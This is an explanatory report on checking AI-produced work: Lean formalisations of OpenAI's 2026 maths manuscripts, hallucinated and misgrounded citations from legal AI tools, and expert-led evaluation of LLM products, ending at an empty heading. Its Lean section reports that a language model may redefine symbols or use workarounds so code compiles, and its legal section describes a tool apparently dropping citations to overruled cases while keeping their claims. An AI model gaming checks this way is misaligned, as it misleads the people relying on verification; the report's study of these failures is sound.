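On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, covering 372 problems, written by a model it had not released. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. It supplied Lean code for many proofs and promised to add more. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), mathematicians advising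 OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument of one manuscript and that two others depended on the same construction. OpenAI withdrew all three a day after their release, including one on Weil classes on abelian eightfolds, a test case for the Hodge conjecture.

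None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, as Xena notes. This is only weak evidence that formalisation catches sign errors, because all three withdrawals came from a single error. About 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so that error was more likely than not to fall among them by chance.

The Xena post reports that around 45% of the papers in the release, roughly 325, came with some Lean code. It later refers to 290 theorems with code.

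| What is counted | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Manuscripts | 722 |
| Problems they address | 372 |
| Manuscripts with some Lean code | about 325 |
| Theorems with Lean code | 290 |
| Theorems whose code does not state the paper's main theorem | about 38 |

The two figures, 290 theorems and 325 papers, probably differ because one result can have several papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* groups 188 of the papers into 103 families of related results, or nearly two papers per family. The figures are compatible if most formalised theorems have code attached to one paper and a few have it attached to two or more. The catalogue also gives its "Lean" badge to a whole family, so a reader can't tell from the badge alone which of the papers has code.

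### Four questions about a "checked in Lean" claim

Xena sets out four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it, particularly when an AI system wrote the code:

1. Does the statement in the code match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

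For many of the papers in OpenAI's release, nobody had answered all four questions when the post appeared in November. The post's author expected the papers to pass but said that people hadn't run the tests.

For around 38 of the 290 theorems in the release, or 13%, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The main theorem of Paper 194 is Lech's multiplicity conjecture in full generality. The conjecture, open since 1960, is that a certain measure of how singular a ring is cannot fall when the ring is extended in a particular way. The main theorem in the Lean code is instead the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls "already an impressive achievement". A Mastodon commenter, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same kind of gap.

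OpenAI never said that the code for these papers covered the main theorems. Xena's impression is that the company published before some formalisations were complete. The kernel made no error here either, since the code proves the theorems stated in it. The false pass occurs when a reader sees Lean code beside a paper and wrongly concludes that Lean checked the main result.

A Lean expert can usually compare the two statements easily, but the comparison becomes hard when Mathlib lacks the definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom formalised a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The file with its statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-written library, and about 5,600 of them hold the definitions that matter.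 Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list.

Xena considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because the theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. A wrong definition would tend to leave a real group off, and the theorem would then be false and have no proof. But this argument covers only mistakes that make the list too short. If one entry accidentally fitted every group, the theorem would be trivial, as it was for the perfect numbers, and would still have a proof.

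Xena's post describes an attempt to check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic had formalised in 13 million lines of code. Anthropic asked the post's author to look at it, but the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claims about the code until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled. Whether code compiles also depends on the version of Lean, because new releases come out every month and can break old code. The Lean community therefore tells authors to publish a full project that records which versions it needs.

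**Proving the theorem as stated.** Listing the axioms exposes gaps and invented assumptions, but code can mislead in other ways, such as by redefining a familiar symbol. Freer and Subramanian note that a language model can do this without trying to deceive anyone, since it will look for workarounds that make the code compile. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a "challenge" file that contains the statement without a proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement, using the same definitions and only the permitted axioms.

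A pass is therefore useful only if the challenge file states the intended theorem, and the manual lists human error in that file as a remaining risk. In OpenAI's repository, the challenge for the Lech paper is the corollary, so a pass would leave the conjecture unchecked.

A bug in the kernel, which Cook had thought very unlikely, came to light in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple number sequence, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the developers pushed a fix an hour after someone traced the fault and reported it. An independently written kernel also accepted the false proof, but only in an out-of-date version with an unrelated bug of its own. The fault was in the program, not in Lean's logic, and ordinary proofs would not have triggered it.

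The developers have since made such failures less likely. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean comes with four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them. A false theorem would now have to pass several programs with different code. Under close supervision by a Lean developer, Claude wrote one of the four additional kernels and proved it consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent.

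Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to 26 Lean files that a language model wrote for the site. The files support pages that described theorems as machine-checked. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now relied on the axiom of choice although their pages ruled it out. After repairs, six kernels accepted all 26 files. Checking the first question revealed more problems, because thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the theorems in the files proved. Twenty other possible discrepancies remained. In most of those, the file proved something exact about its own definition, while the page discussed the real thing the definition stood for. AI agents compared the pages with the files, which suggests that a model judge can find some mismatches, but nobody has measured how many it misses.

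### When the paper's argument differs from the code's

Even when the formal statement matches the one in the paper, the paper's proof may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. It factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although p(0) = 1. They asked ChatGPT-6 to write this argument in Lean. The model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of the theorem, but the written proof is still wrong. A sign error like the one in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscript could survive formalisation in the same way if the theorem was true and the model repaired the argument only in the code.

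Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between a paper and its Lean code in a much more important case. OpenAI has proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and it published the paper and code together. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest lemma in the code is weaker because it needs m + 5. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different method.

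These differences don't undermine the main theorem, which Lean checked using the code's own lemmas. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's lemmas are false. But a mathematician who uses the stronger lemma in new work will be relying on something Lean never checked, so Bastounis and colleagues argue that written proofs still need ordinary peer review. They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, a classic problem that no program can solve. That result concerns all possible texts, so people can still compare two particular lemmas. When the researchers pointed ChatGPT-6 to the lemma, it found the extra derivative in less than four minutes.

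Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the paper-and-code pairs in OpenAI's October release "diverge in subtle or significant ways", and that most of the papers are impenetrable. They have little doubt that the Navier–Stokes result is correct, but their confidence comes from the Lean code because they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

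### What is left for mathematicians to read and judge

Lean greatly reduces how much an expert must read to know that a theorem is true. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a reader can check a one-line statement instead of reading 13 million lines of proof. Mathlib's maintainers have already checked its statements of several famous theorems and conjectures. For a theorem that Mathlib doesn't state, the Lean community requires a Lean expert to confirm the statement as part of verification.

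In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) reports probably being the worst student in the class, yet needing only about ten hours of classes to check confidently that AI-written code had formalised Taylor's own papers correctly. Taylor had the advantage of knowing exactly what the theorems were supposed to say. But authors can read their intention into a definition, which may be why Freer and Subramanian want someone other than the author to read the formal statement. They want this done before anyone puts effort into a proof. An outsider checking the formalisation of the sporadic groups would need to know group theory as well as Lean, and would have thousands of lines to read.

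Lean does not assess whether a correct theorem is worth having. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich explains that a journal judges whether a paper's mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, for example, but that result would not interest a journal.

Correct code can also be unacceptable to the people who would have to work with it, like the patches that software maintainers refused. Avigad and colleagues describe a project to formalise results on the densest packing of spheres in higher dimensions. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise the results before the project's team had finished. The team tried to clean up the AI-written code for its own version, but found it better to discard it and start again, still with a lot of help from AI. Nobody had seriously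 doubted the theorems, so the team wanted a formalisation that others could learn from and build on. Buzzard praised Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and is continuing a separate formalisation of a more modern proof.

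## Legal research tools and citations that do not support the claim

A legal citation can mislead much like Lean code that proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. In the United States and other common-law countries, courts follow rules from earlier decisions, so lawyers cite decisions to support the rules they assert. A cited decision may be real and easy to find, yet have nothing to do with the rule, or even reject it.

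### Three levels of checking a citation

American case citations usually give a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of court reports and a page number. A program can check this format by matching a pattern, and a database lookup can show whether a case with the given name exists at that location. A lawyer normally has to read the case to find out whether it supports the proposition it is cited for, and whether that proposition is still good law.

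The lookup has to cover the name as well as the number. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of a model that cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". There is a case at 995 F.2d 348, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

A citation can also pass the format check and the lookup and still be badly wrong. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues report an answer about car searches from Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's legal research tool. According to the answer, when a driver can't produce identification, police may search the places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. The answer presented the California case *Arturo D.* as upholding such a search without a warrant, and cited *People v. Lopez*, 8 Cal. 5th 353.

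| Level | Question | What settles it | Result for *Lopez* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format | Does the citation have the right parts in the right order? | Pattern matching | Pass |
| Existence | Is there a case at that location with that name? | Database lookup | Pass |
| Support and standing | Does the case support the proposition, and is the proposition still good law? | A lawyer's reading | Fail |

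*Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* A lawyer who relied on the answer would tell a court that police may carry out a search that the cited case prohibited.

Citators, which are services that record how later decisions have treated a case, give some help with the last level. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research platform, puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law on at least one point, but a lawyer still has to work out which point. In this example the lawyer would also have to look up *Arturo D.* in the citator, because *Lopez* did not lose its authority by overturning that case. Magesh and colleagues found a similar problem in an answer about abortion law. The answer cited a case that had not been overturned, and the tool displayed a positive citator symbol beside it. But the answer relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled.

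### The Stanford study of 2024

The car-search answer comes from the first systematic test of commercial AI tools for legal research, which a team mostly at Stanford University ran in spring 2024. The tools used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. Vendors had advertised that this method eliminated, or nearly eliminated, hallucinations, the false content that language models make up. LexisNexis, for example, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

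Magesh and colleagues compiled 202 questions, taking 20 from an existing legal benchmark and 20 from a bar exam prep course, and writing or adapting the other 162. Eighty were general research questions, and 70 depended on a particular place or time, such as those on which federal appeals courts disagree. Another 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The team publicly registered the questions before the test so that it could not choose them based on the tools' performance.

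The researchers then read the answers and the sources they cited, relying on their own legal expertise, and put each answer in one of three groups:

- **Accurate:** the answer is correct, and valid references to applicable legal documents support its key claims. An answer that covers only part of the question can still count as correct.
- **Incomplete:** the tool declines to answer, gives something irrelevant, or makes correct claims without citing anything.
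- **Hallucinated:** the answer contains false information or is "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a source for a key claim but misinterprets the source or uses one that doesn't apply.

An answer can be misgrounded even if its claim is true. The researchers give the hypothetical example of an answer that correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about something else.

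To test these definitions, a fourth person who had seen only the written criteria regraded 48 answers. The new verdicts matched the original ones on 41 answers (85.4%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. That is good agreement for work of this kind, though two people with the same instructions still disagreed on seven answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
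| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

A single false statement was enough for a whole answer to count as hallucinated. This put Westlaw's tool at a disadvantage because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. But many of its errors were elementary. In four of the ten examples that the researchers print, it stated the opposite of what a court had held. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of its hallucinated answers. For Lexis+ AI, the most common cause was a failure to retrieve the right documents, which contributed to 47% of its hallucinated answers.

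Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the statement first and then withheld citations to any case with a red flag. If so, a check meant to keep bad law out of the answer removed only the citation, which would have led a lawyer to the problem.

### The dispute with the vendors

The first version of the Stanford study, released in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a library of guides and checklists for practising lawyers, and not Westlaw's research tool. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) quotes a critic, Lambert, who told the researchers to use "the ACTUAL LEGAL RESEARCH TOOL". Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used its product for something it was not built to do.

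The criticism of the comparison was fair, but the researchers had asked for the other tool three times and Thomson Reuters had refused. The two sides differ on when that changed. Magesh and colleagues write that the company gave them access after the results came out. Thomson Reuters writes in *AI on Trial* that it pointed them to the right product and provided access in the days before publication.

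In the new test, the tool Thomson Reuters had recommended hallucinated about twice as often as the one it had objected to. The company replied that its own testing showed approximately 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", as quoted by Practice Source. LexisNexis had meanwhile used the first version of the study in its publicity. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* tells customers that its tool was accurate more than three times as often as its rival's, but the rival product in that comparison wasn't designed for the job.

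The figures of 90% and 42% could both have been reported honestly, because the tests probably used different questions and standards. The Stanford team deliberately chose hard questions and did not claim to estimate the error rate in everyday use. Its accuracy figure also excludes answers that were merely incomplete. Counting only invented cases as hallucinations would produce a much lower rate, and Magesh and colleagues quote a Thomson Reuters executive who seemed to use the word that way. Likewise, if each link leads to a real document, the LexisNexis promise holds only in the sense that the cited documents exist, and the *Lopez* citation was hallucination-free in that sense.

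The percentages describe products from early 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test. The distinction between citing a real source and citing one that supports the claim is less dated.

### The Vals reports of 2025

Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, published two reports in 2025 that compared legal AI products with lawyers who worked without generative AI. The *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February, covered seven tasks, most of which involved working with documents. The lawyers did not know they were in a study. The best product scored 94.8% on questions about a document's contents, compared with 70.1% for the lawyers. The lawyers did better at redlining (marking up changes to a contract), scoring 79.7% against the best product's 65.0%.

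Vals AI used a model judge for grading in February. For each element of the right answer, the judge received a reference response and some guidance, and returned a pass or fail with an explanation. Vals AI estimated that grading by hand would have taken one person more than 400 hours. When its *VLAIR* covered legal research in October, Vals AI switched to human graders because a research question can have several acceptable answers. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response without knowing who or what had written it.

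The October study used 200 questions about US law, with reference answers from law firms. The four AI products, including ChatGPT, scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The lawyers scored lower partly because their answers were short. Their answer on whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations left out the exceptions and cited a case that wasn't authoritative. It scored 18%, while every AI product scored 80% or more. But the lawyers scored 100% on a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker", which they recognised as a securities question. Some products took it to be about real estate.

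Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score, "authoritativeness" 40%, and clarity 10%. To get full marks for authoritativeness, a response had to include at least the citations in the reference answer. It lost a point if its sources were valid but weaker, such as a lower court's ruling on a matter that a higher court had also decided. This standard is finer than checking only whether sources support the claim, and it is the criterion on which the three specialist products did better than ChatGPT, by six points on average.

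But a clear and correct response would still score 60% if none of its citations supported it, although the Stanford researchers would have counted it as hallucinated. The overall scores therefore can't show how often a product cited a case for a claim the case doesn't support, or whether the problem has shrunk since 2024.

The grading also had problems. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer was three, which was correct as of March 2025, but Colorado's law lapsed on 1 July. Vals AI collected the responses later that month, when ChatGPT's answer of two was correct. ChatGPT did not attempt to answer another question, but the graders gave it half a point on average, "for unknown reasons" according to Vals AI.

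The largest vendors were missing from Vals AI's second study. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and those that had signed up for legal research in the first study chose not to take part in the second. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* mentions the market leaders' absence in its headline. Vals AI had planned to repeat its studies every year, but no 2026 edition of the legal research report seems to have appeared, so the current generation of models has no comparable score.

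### False citations in court filings

The best-known count of false citations in court comes from Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris who keeps a public list of decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in filings. In late December 2025, the list contained about 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 12 October 2026, it had roughly tripled to 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the company Vaquill's blog.

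The list includes only cases in which a judge or an opponent noticed the problem and a court wrote about it, so greater vigilance could explain part of the growth. Errors that go unnoticed are more likely to be real cases cited for the wrong proposition than invented cases, since anyone with a database can check whether a case exists. Charlotin records "fabricated" and "misrepresented" material separately, and the entry for one Maryland case from January 2026 has both.

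False citations have not declined steadily with newer models. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false only if no such case existed or the name didn't match. The false citation rate fell from about 25% with early models to 1.23% with a version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less familiar cases, which take longer to check. The study doesn't cover models from 2026.

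Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model can do the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs written before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 AI-written summaries of cases. GPT-5, with access to legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors. It found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references.

It also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines recall (the share of errors found) with precision (the share of alarms that are right), was 55.0%:

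F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At 84.4% recall, precision works out to about 41%, so roughly three in five alarms were false. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. That share should be much lower in a typical brief, which would make the share of false alarms higher. The recall on misrepresented holdings probably also overstates the checker's ability, because 258 of the 300 summaries were wrong and flagging every summary would have caught them all. A system like this could help a lawyer decide where to look first, but it could not replace the lawyer's own reading. The researchers' version did find several real errors in old briefs to state supreme courts.

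### What professional rules require

In the United States, the main national guidance on lawyers' use of generative AI is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in 2024. In it, the ABA applies its model rules of conduct, which most states have adopted in some version. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of a tool's capabilities and limitations, and they must verify its output. The "appropriate amount of independent verification or review" depends on the tool and the task (quoted in Williams, 2026, *From Process to Evidence*). Presumably a list of cases that a lawyer will use as a starting point needs less checking than a brief ready to file.

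The ABA also allows less checking when earlier testing gives a lawyer a reasonable basis for relying on a tool's results. An article in the National Law Review calls this inconsistent because the same opinion describes the technology as "a rapidly moving target", so good results last week may be a poor guide to today's version. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, objects more broadly that to match the checking to the task, a lawyer needs to know how often a tool fails at that task, how serious the failures are and how easily a reviewer would catch them. Williams finds no adequate body of evidence on any of these for legal work.

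Courts have been more specific about the lower levels of checking. In March 2026, New York adopted a rule, in force since June, with a model text that individual judges may apply. It requires anyone who files a document prepared with AI, including people without a lawyer, to review it carefully and make sure that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious" cases. By signing, filers certify that they have done so, and they risk sanctions if they have not. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes another new court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A database lookup would satisfy most of this wording. Whether "accurately cited" covers the *Lopez* error is debatable, but a lawyer's general duties of competence and honesty surely cover it.

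Judges have punished lawyers for false citations since *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which lawyers submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented. Liu and colleagues report that courts have since imposed heavier penalties because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". In 2024, a federal court in Ohio warned that it would disregard case citations that did not identify the exact page. A page reference makes it much quicker to check whether a case supports the claim, although it doesn't prove that the case does.

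### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that whatever time lawyers save with AI will be matched by a greater need to check its output by hand, so its net value to them will often be negligible. Magesh and colleagues had described a similar dilemma, in which lawyers either verify every proposition and citation, and lose much of the promised efficiency, or skip the checks and neglect their duties. Some lawyers have told courts that they did not check AI-generated citations because they lacked the time.

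Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies from a legal practitioner's standpoint that checking was always part of the job. It argues that competent lawyers already review junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting with a blank page. It also points out that Yuvaraj measured nothing, and that long before ChatGPT, many litigators relied on cases they hadn't read. Clio's *How to Verify Legal AI Outputs (Legal Quality Control Checklist)* likewise says that checking generally takes less time than doing the task without AI. Clio sells legal AI software, and it offers no measurements either.

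A reader who has practised law in the UK for more than three decades replied in a comment on Slaw that AI creates a new kind of checking. Lawyers who find cases through textbooks and citators know the cases are real, whereas someone looking for an invented case will never find it and may take a long time to be sure it does not exist.

Neither side has timed lawyers at work, but the levels of checking help show where they disagree. Software can do much of the search for invented cases, so that step should take lawyers less time. Reading the cases is slower, but lawyers who did the research themselves ought to have read them anyway, so for them the time saved on drafting is a real saving. The saving disappears if the tool cites many more cases than the lawyer would have, or if the lawyer would not otherwise have read them.

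Yuvaraj's argument is strongest for cases that the tool failed to cite. Williams notes that nothing in a draft reveals a missing authority, and that the only way to find one is to redo the research the tool was supposed to do. One New York judge has identified this as a major problem in AI-generated filings, which ignore binding rulings by the appeals court. Even if a lawyer confirms that every citation in such a filing is real, accurate and still good law, the argument could fail because of a decision it never mentions.

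## How development teams bring subject experts into evaluation

A team building a new AI product usually has to write its own standard for acceptable output, whereas a lawyer checking a brief can consult court rules and professional guidance. Developers rarely know the field well enough to write that standard alone. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products with language models, for uses ranging from clinical notes to voice systems in cars. Fifteen of them described working with domain experts throughout development, though three said they were expensive to recruit.

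### A chatbot for university teachers

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week study of one development team, from June to August 2025. The team's three developers were building InstructAI, a chatbot to advise teachers at a private American university on matters such as student engagement. Most of the experts came from the university's teaching centre, where consultants give this advice in person.

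Szymanski joined the team as an observer, taking part in discussions but leaving the decisions to others. Szymanski attended the daily meetings, read the team's messages and took notes through 70.8 hours of work. Near the end, Szymanski interviewed the developers, the scholar who set the project's goals and several of the experts.

The team first needed examples of good advice to train the chatbot and to compare its answers against. It hoped to record real consultations, but gave up because recording might discourage teachers and damage their trust in the service. It then staged four consultations, but the transcripts were full of filler and took too long to clean. Finally, the developers built a simulator that played a teacher with a problem, and paid 18 experts to type advice to it whenever they had time. This produced more than 130 dialogues.

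The experts also helped write the criteria for judging InstructAI's answers. The developers had drafted some from online guides to good practice, but found them too generic. The developers then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, which took nine hours of expert time. The experts edited the draft, compared a model judge's scores with their own opinions of the same answers, and then tried the chatbot. Where they disagreed with the judge, they clarified the wording, adjusted the scales or added context.

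Most of these edits were small because the experts could not rerun the judge to see whether a change affected its scores. One expert suggested rerunning it during the session. Some also found it hard to remember that they were there to improve the judge's criteria rather than review the chatbot.

### What the team did when expert time ran short

The team decided that 130 dialogues were too few for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, so it generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on the experts' dialogues. Nobody had time to evaluate these before training, and the team looked only at the fine-tuned chatbot's answers.

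The experts soon stopped reviewing those answers as well, because it was too tedious to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating and a reason. The developers took over, believing the workshops had given them a reasonable sense of how the experts would judge.

| Work | Experts | Developers | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example consultations | Wrote the advice | Built the simulator | Played the teacher |
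| Training data | Supplied the dialogues to imitate | Decided to expand the set | Wrote 1,000 dialogues |
| Criteria | Revised them in workshops | Wrote the first draft | Gave trial scores |
| Rating of answers | Started, then stopped | Took over | Scored InstructAI and a standard GPT model |

The experts seem to have lacked patience as much as time. One expert worked on the simulator for 15 to 20 minutes at a time and got through two or three dialogues before the problems began to repeat. At that pace, all 130 dialogues would have taken about 11 to 22 hours, split among 18 people. The same expert thought speaking instead of typing would make it easier to keep going.

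Experts also cared about who would benefit from their work. Several trusted the project because their university ran it, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a company. One worried about giving "tips and tricks" to a system that might do their job. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts in advance whether their contributions will go into training, evaluation or the released product.

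The judge is the weakest part of the arrangement. The developers adjusted its instructions until its rankings came closer to the ratings from experts and developers. The study describes no test against new expert ratings, so the judge's rankings may reflect the developers' idea of what experts want. The technical lead also said that adding to the instructions could change the scores.

When choosing criteria, the lead questioned any on which most answers scored perfectly. This helps when comparing two models but would be dangerous as a general rule. A pharmacy, for example, would want to keep a check for lethal doses even though nearly every answer should pass it.

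The study covered one team at one university and ended before the chatbot's release. The project manager guessed that expert input could improve the criteria from six out of ten to nine, but nobody measured whether it made the chatbot's advice better.

### The feedback loop, step by step

Gren and Dobslaw would give experts much more control than they had at the university. In their framework, developers provide the tools and cannot overrule an expert on a question about the field. The work has four stages:

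- Specification, in which experts decide what counts as a good answer. For example, an HR expert may insist that certain answers never go out without advice to consult HR, even when they are technically correct.
- Preparation of the documents the system relies on. In one HR system, converting untidy Word files into clean structured text "improved answer accuracy substantially", though the paper gives no figure.
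- Validation, which typically takes three to five rounds. Early rounds tend to uncover missing sources, and later ones deal with tone and unusual cases.
- Monitoring after release, with experts continuing to check samples of the system's output.

The evidence for the framework so far is experience from early tests, without measured results. More practical detail comes from hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by Husain and the researcher Shreya Shankar, who teach a paid course on the subject and describe their advice as "sharp opinions". Together with the university study, these sources suggest a loop of eight steps:

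1. Collect real outputs. A random sample shows what is common, while complaints and unusually long conversations help to find rarer problems. Before release, a team can use invented questions, but these can't show how often a failure will occur in practice.
2. Have an expert pass or fail each output and write down why. One of van der Maden's participants, who worked on legal research, found thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons of little use because an answer can go wrong in several specific ways.
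3. Group the reasons into kinds of failure and count them. A model can propose groups, but the expert should check them. It might file "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together as login issues, although they are different problems.
4. Write a criterion for each kind of failure that matters.
5. Turn the criteria that have stopped changing into automated checks. Ordinary code is best where a fixed rule will do. Otherwise the team can build a model judge for that one failure and test it on expert verdicts that nobody used while adjusting it.
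6. Change the system, whether that means its instructions, its documents or the model itself.
7. Rerun the saved cases to see whether the change worked and whether it broke anything that used to pass.
8. Send new kinds of output, and any that the checks leave in doubt, back to the expert.

hamel.dev advises teams to fix obvious problems before building any checks, because a model judge needs at least 100 expert verdicts and regular upkeep.

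Seventeen of the 19 people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had trouble using evaluation results to improve the system. One recalled asking what the team would do about a score of 0.5 for "groundedness", meaning how well answers stick to the source documents, and hearing no plan beyond watching for trends. A low score could come from the instructions, the document search, the model or some combination. With a written reason such as "quotes last year's leaflet", developers at least know where to look first.

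### One turn of the loop, with invented numbers

Suppose a hospital has an assistant that drafts replies to patients' questions about their medicines, and a pharmacist reviews 100 of the drafts. The suggestion on hamel.dev is to allow half an hour for 20 to 50 outputs, or roughly 36 to 90 seconds each. If the pharmacist has to look things up and write a reason for each judgment, each reply will take longer, say three minutes, so the first review takes five hours.

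The pharmacist passes 70 replies and fails 30. With a developer, the pharmacist then spends an hour and a half sorting the reasons and writing criteria:

| Kind of failure | Replies | First response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't ask what else the patient takes | 12 | Add an instruction |
| Doesn't send a patient with a warning sign for urgent care | 9 | Add an instruction |
| Quotes an outdated leaflet | 6 | Replace the leaflets and add a code check for their version |
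| Other | 3 | Keep as saved cases |

After these changes, the team reruns all 100 questions. The pharmacist reads the new replies to the 30 questions that had failed and to 20 that had passed, which takes two and a half hours. Twenty-four of the 30 now pass, but two of the 20 now fail because the assistant asks patients about other medicines they have already listed. The developers reword the instruction that causes this.

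Some patients with warning signs still don't get urgent advice, so the team decides to build a judge for this failure. Nine examples are far too few to test one. The developers search old conversations for patients who mention symptoms, and the pharmacist marks 160 replies pass or fail on this criterion alone, which takes four hours at a minute and a half each. The pharmacist fails 70 and passes 90.

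The team puts 20 of the verdicts into the judge's instructions as examples, uses 70 to improve the instructions, and keeps the last 70 for a single final test. The final test has 30 bad replies and 40 good ones. The judge catches 27 of the bad replies and passes 36 of the good ones, or 90% of each group. Because the test has only 30 bad replies, the judge's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 97%.

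In the following week, 500 patients mention a symptom, and 20 of the replies wrongly leave out urgent advice. If the judge performs as it did in the test, it will flag:

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 480 = 18 + 48 = 66 replies

Nearly three quarters of the 66 replies the judge flags are false alarms, even though it is right nine times in ten, because good replies greatly outnumber bad ones. The pharmacist reads all 66, along with 34 chosen at random from the rest.

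| Pharmacist's task | Replies | Minutes each | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First review, with reasons | 100 | 3 | 5 |
| Grouping and criteria | – | – | 1.5 |
| Rereading after the changes | 50 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Verdicts for the judge | 160 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Flagged and random replies, first week | 100 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | | | 18 |

Reading all 500 replies would have taken 25 hours, then another 25 every week. The loop takes 13 hours to set up and five hours a week after that. Each additional judge adds about four hours.

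The saving has a drawback, since the judge misses two of the 20 dangerous replies and the random sample has only about a 15% chance of including either. The sample is mainly useful for finding new problems that are common. If one in ten of the unflagged replies had a fault nobody had thought of, a sample of 34 would include at least one such reply about 97% of the time.

### Criteria drift

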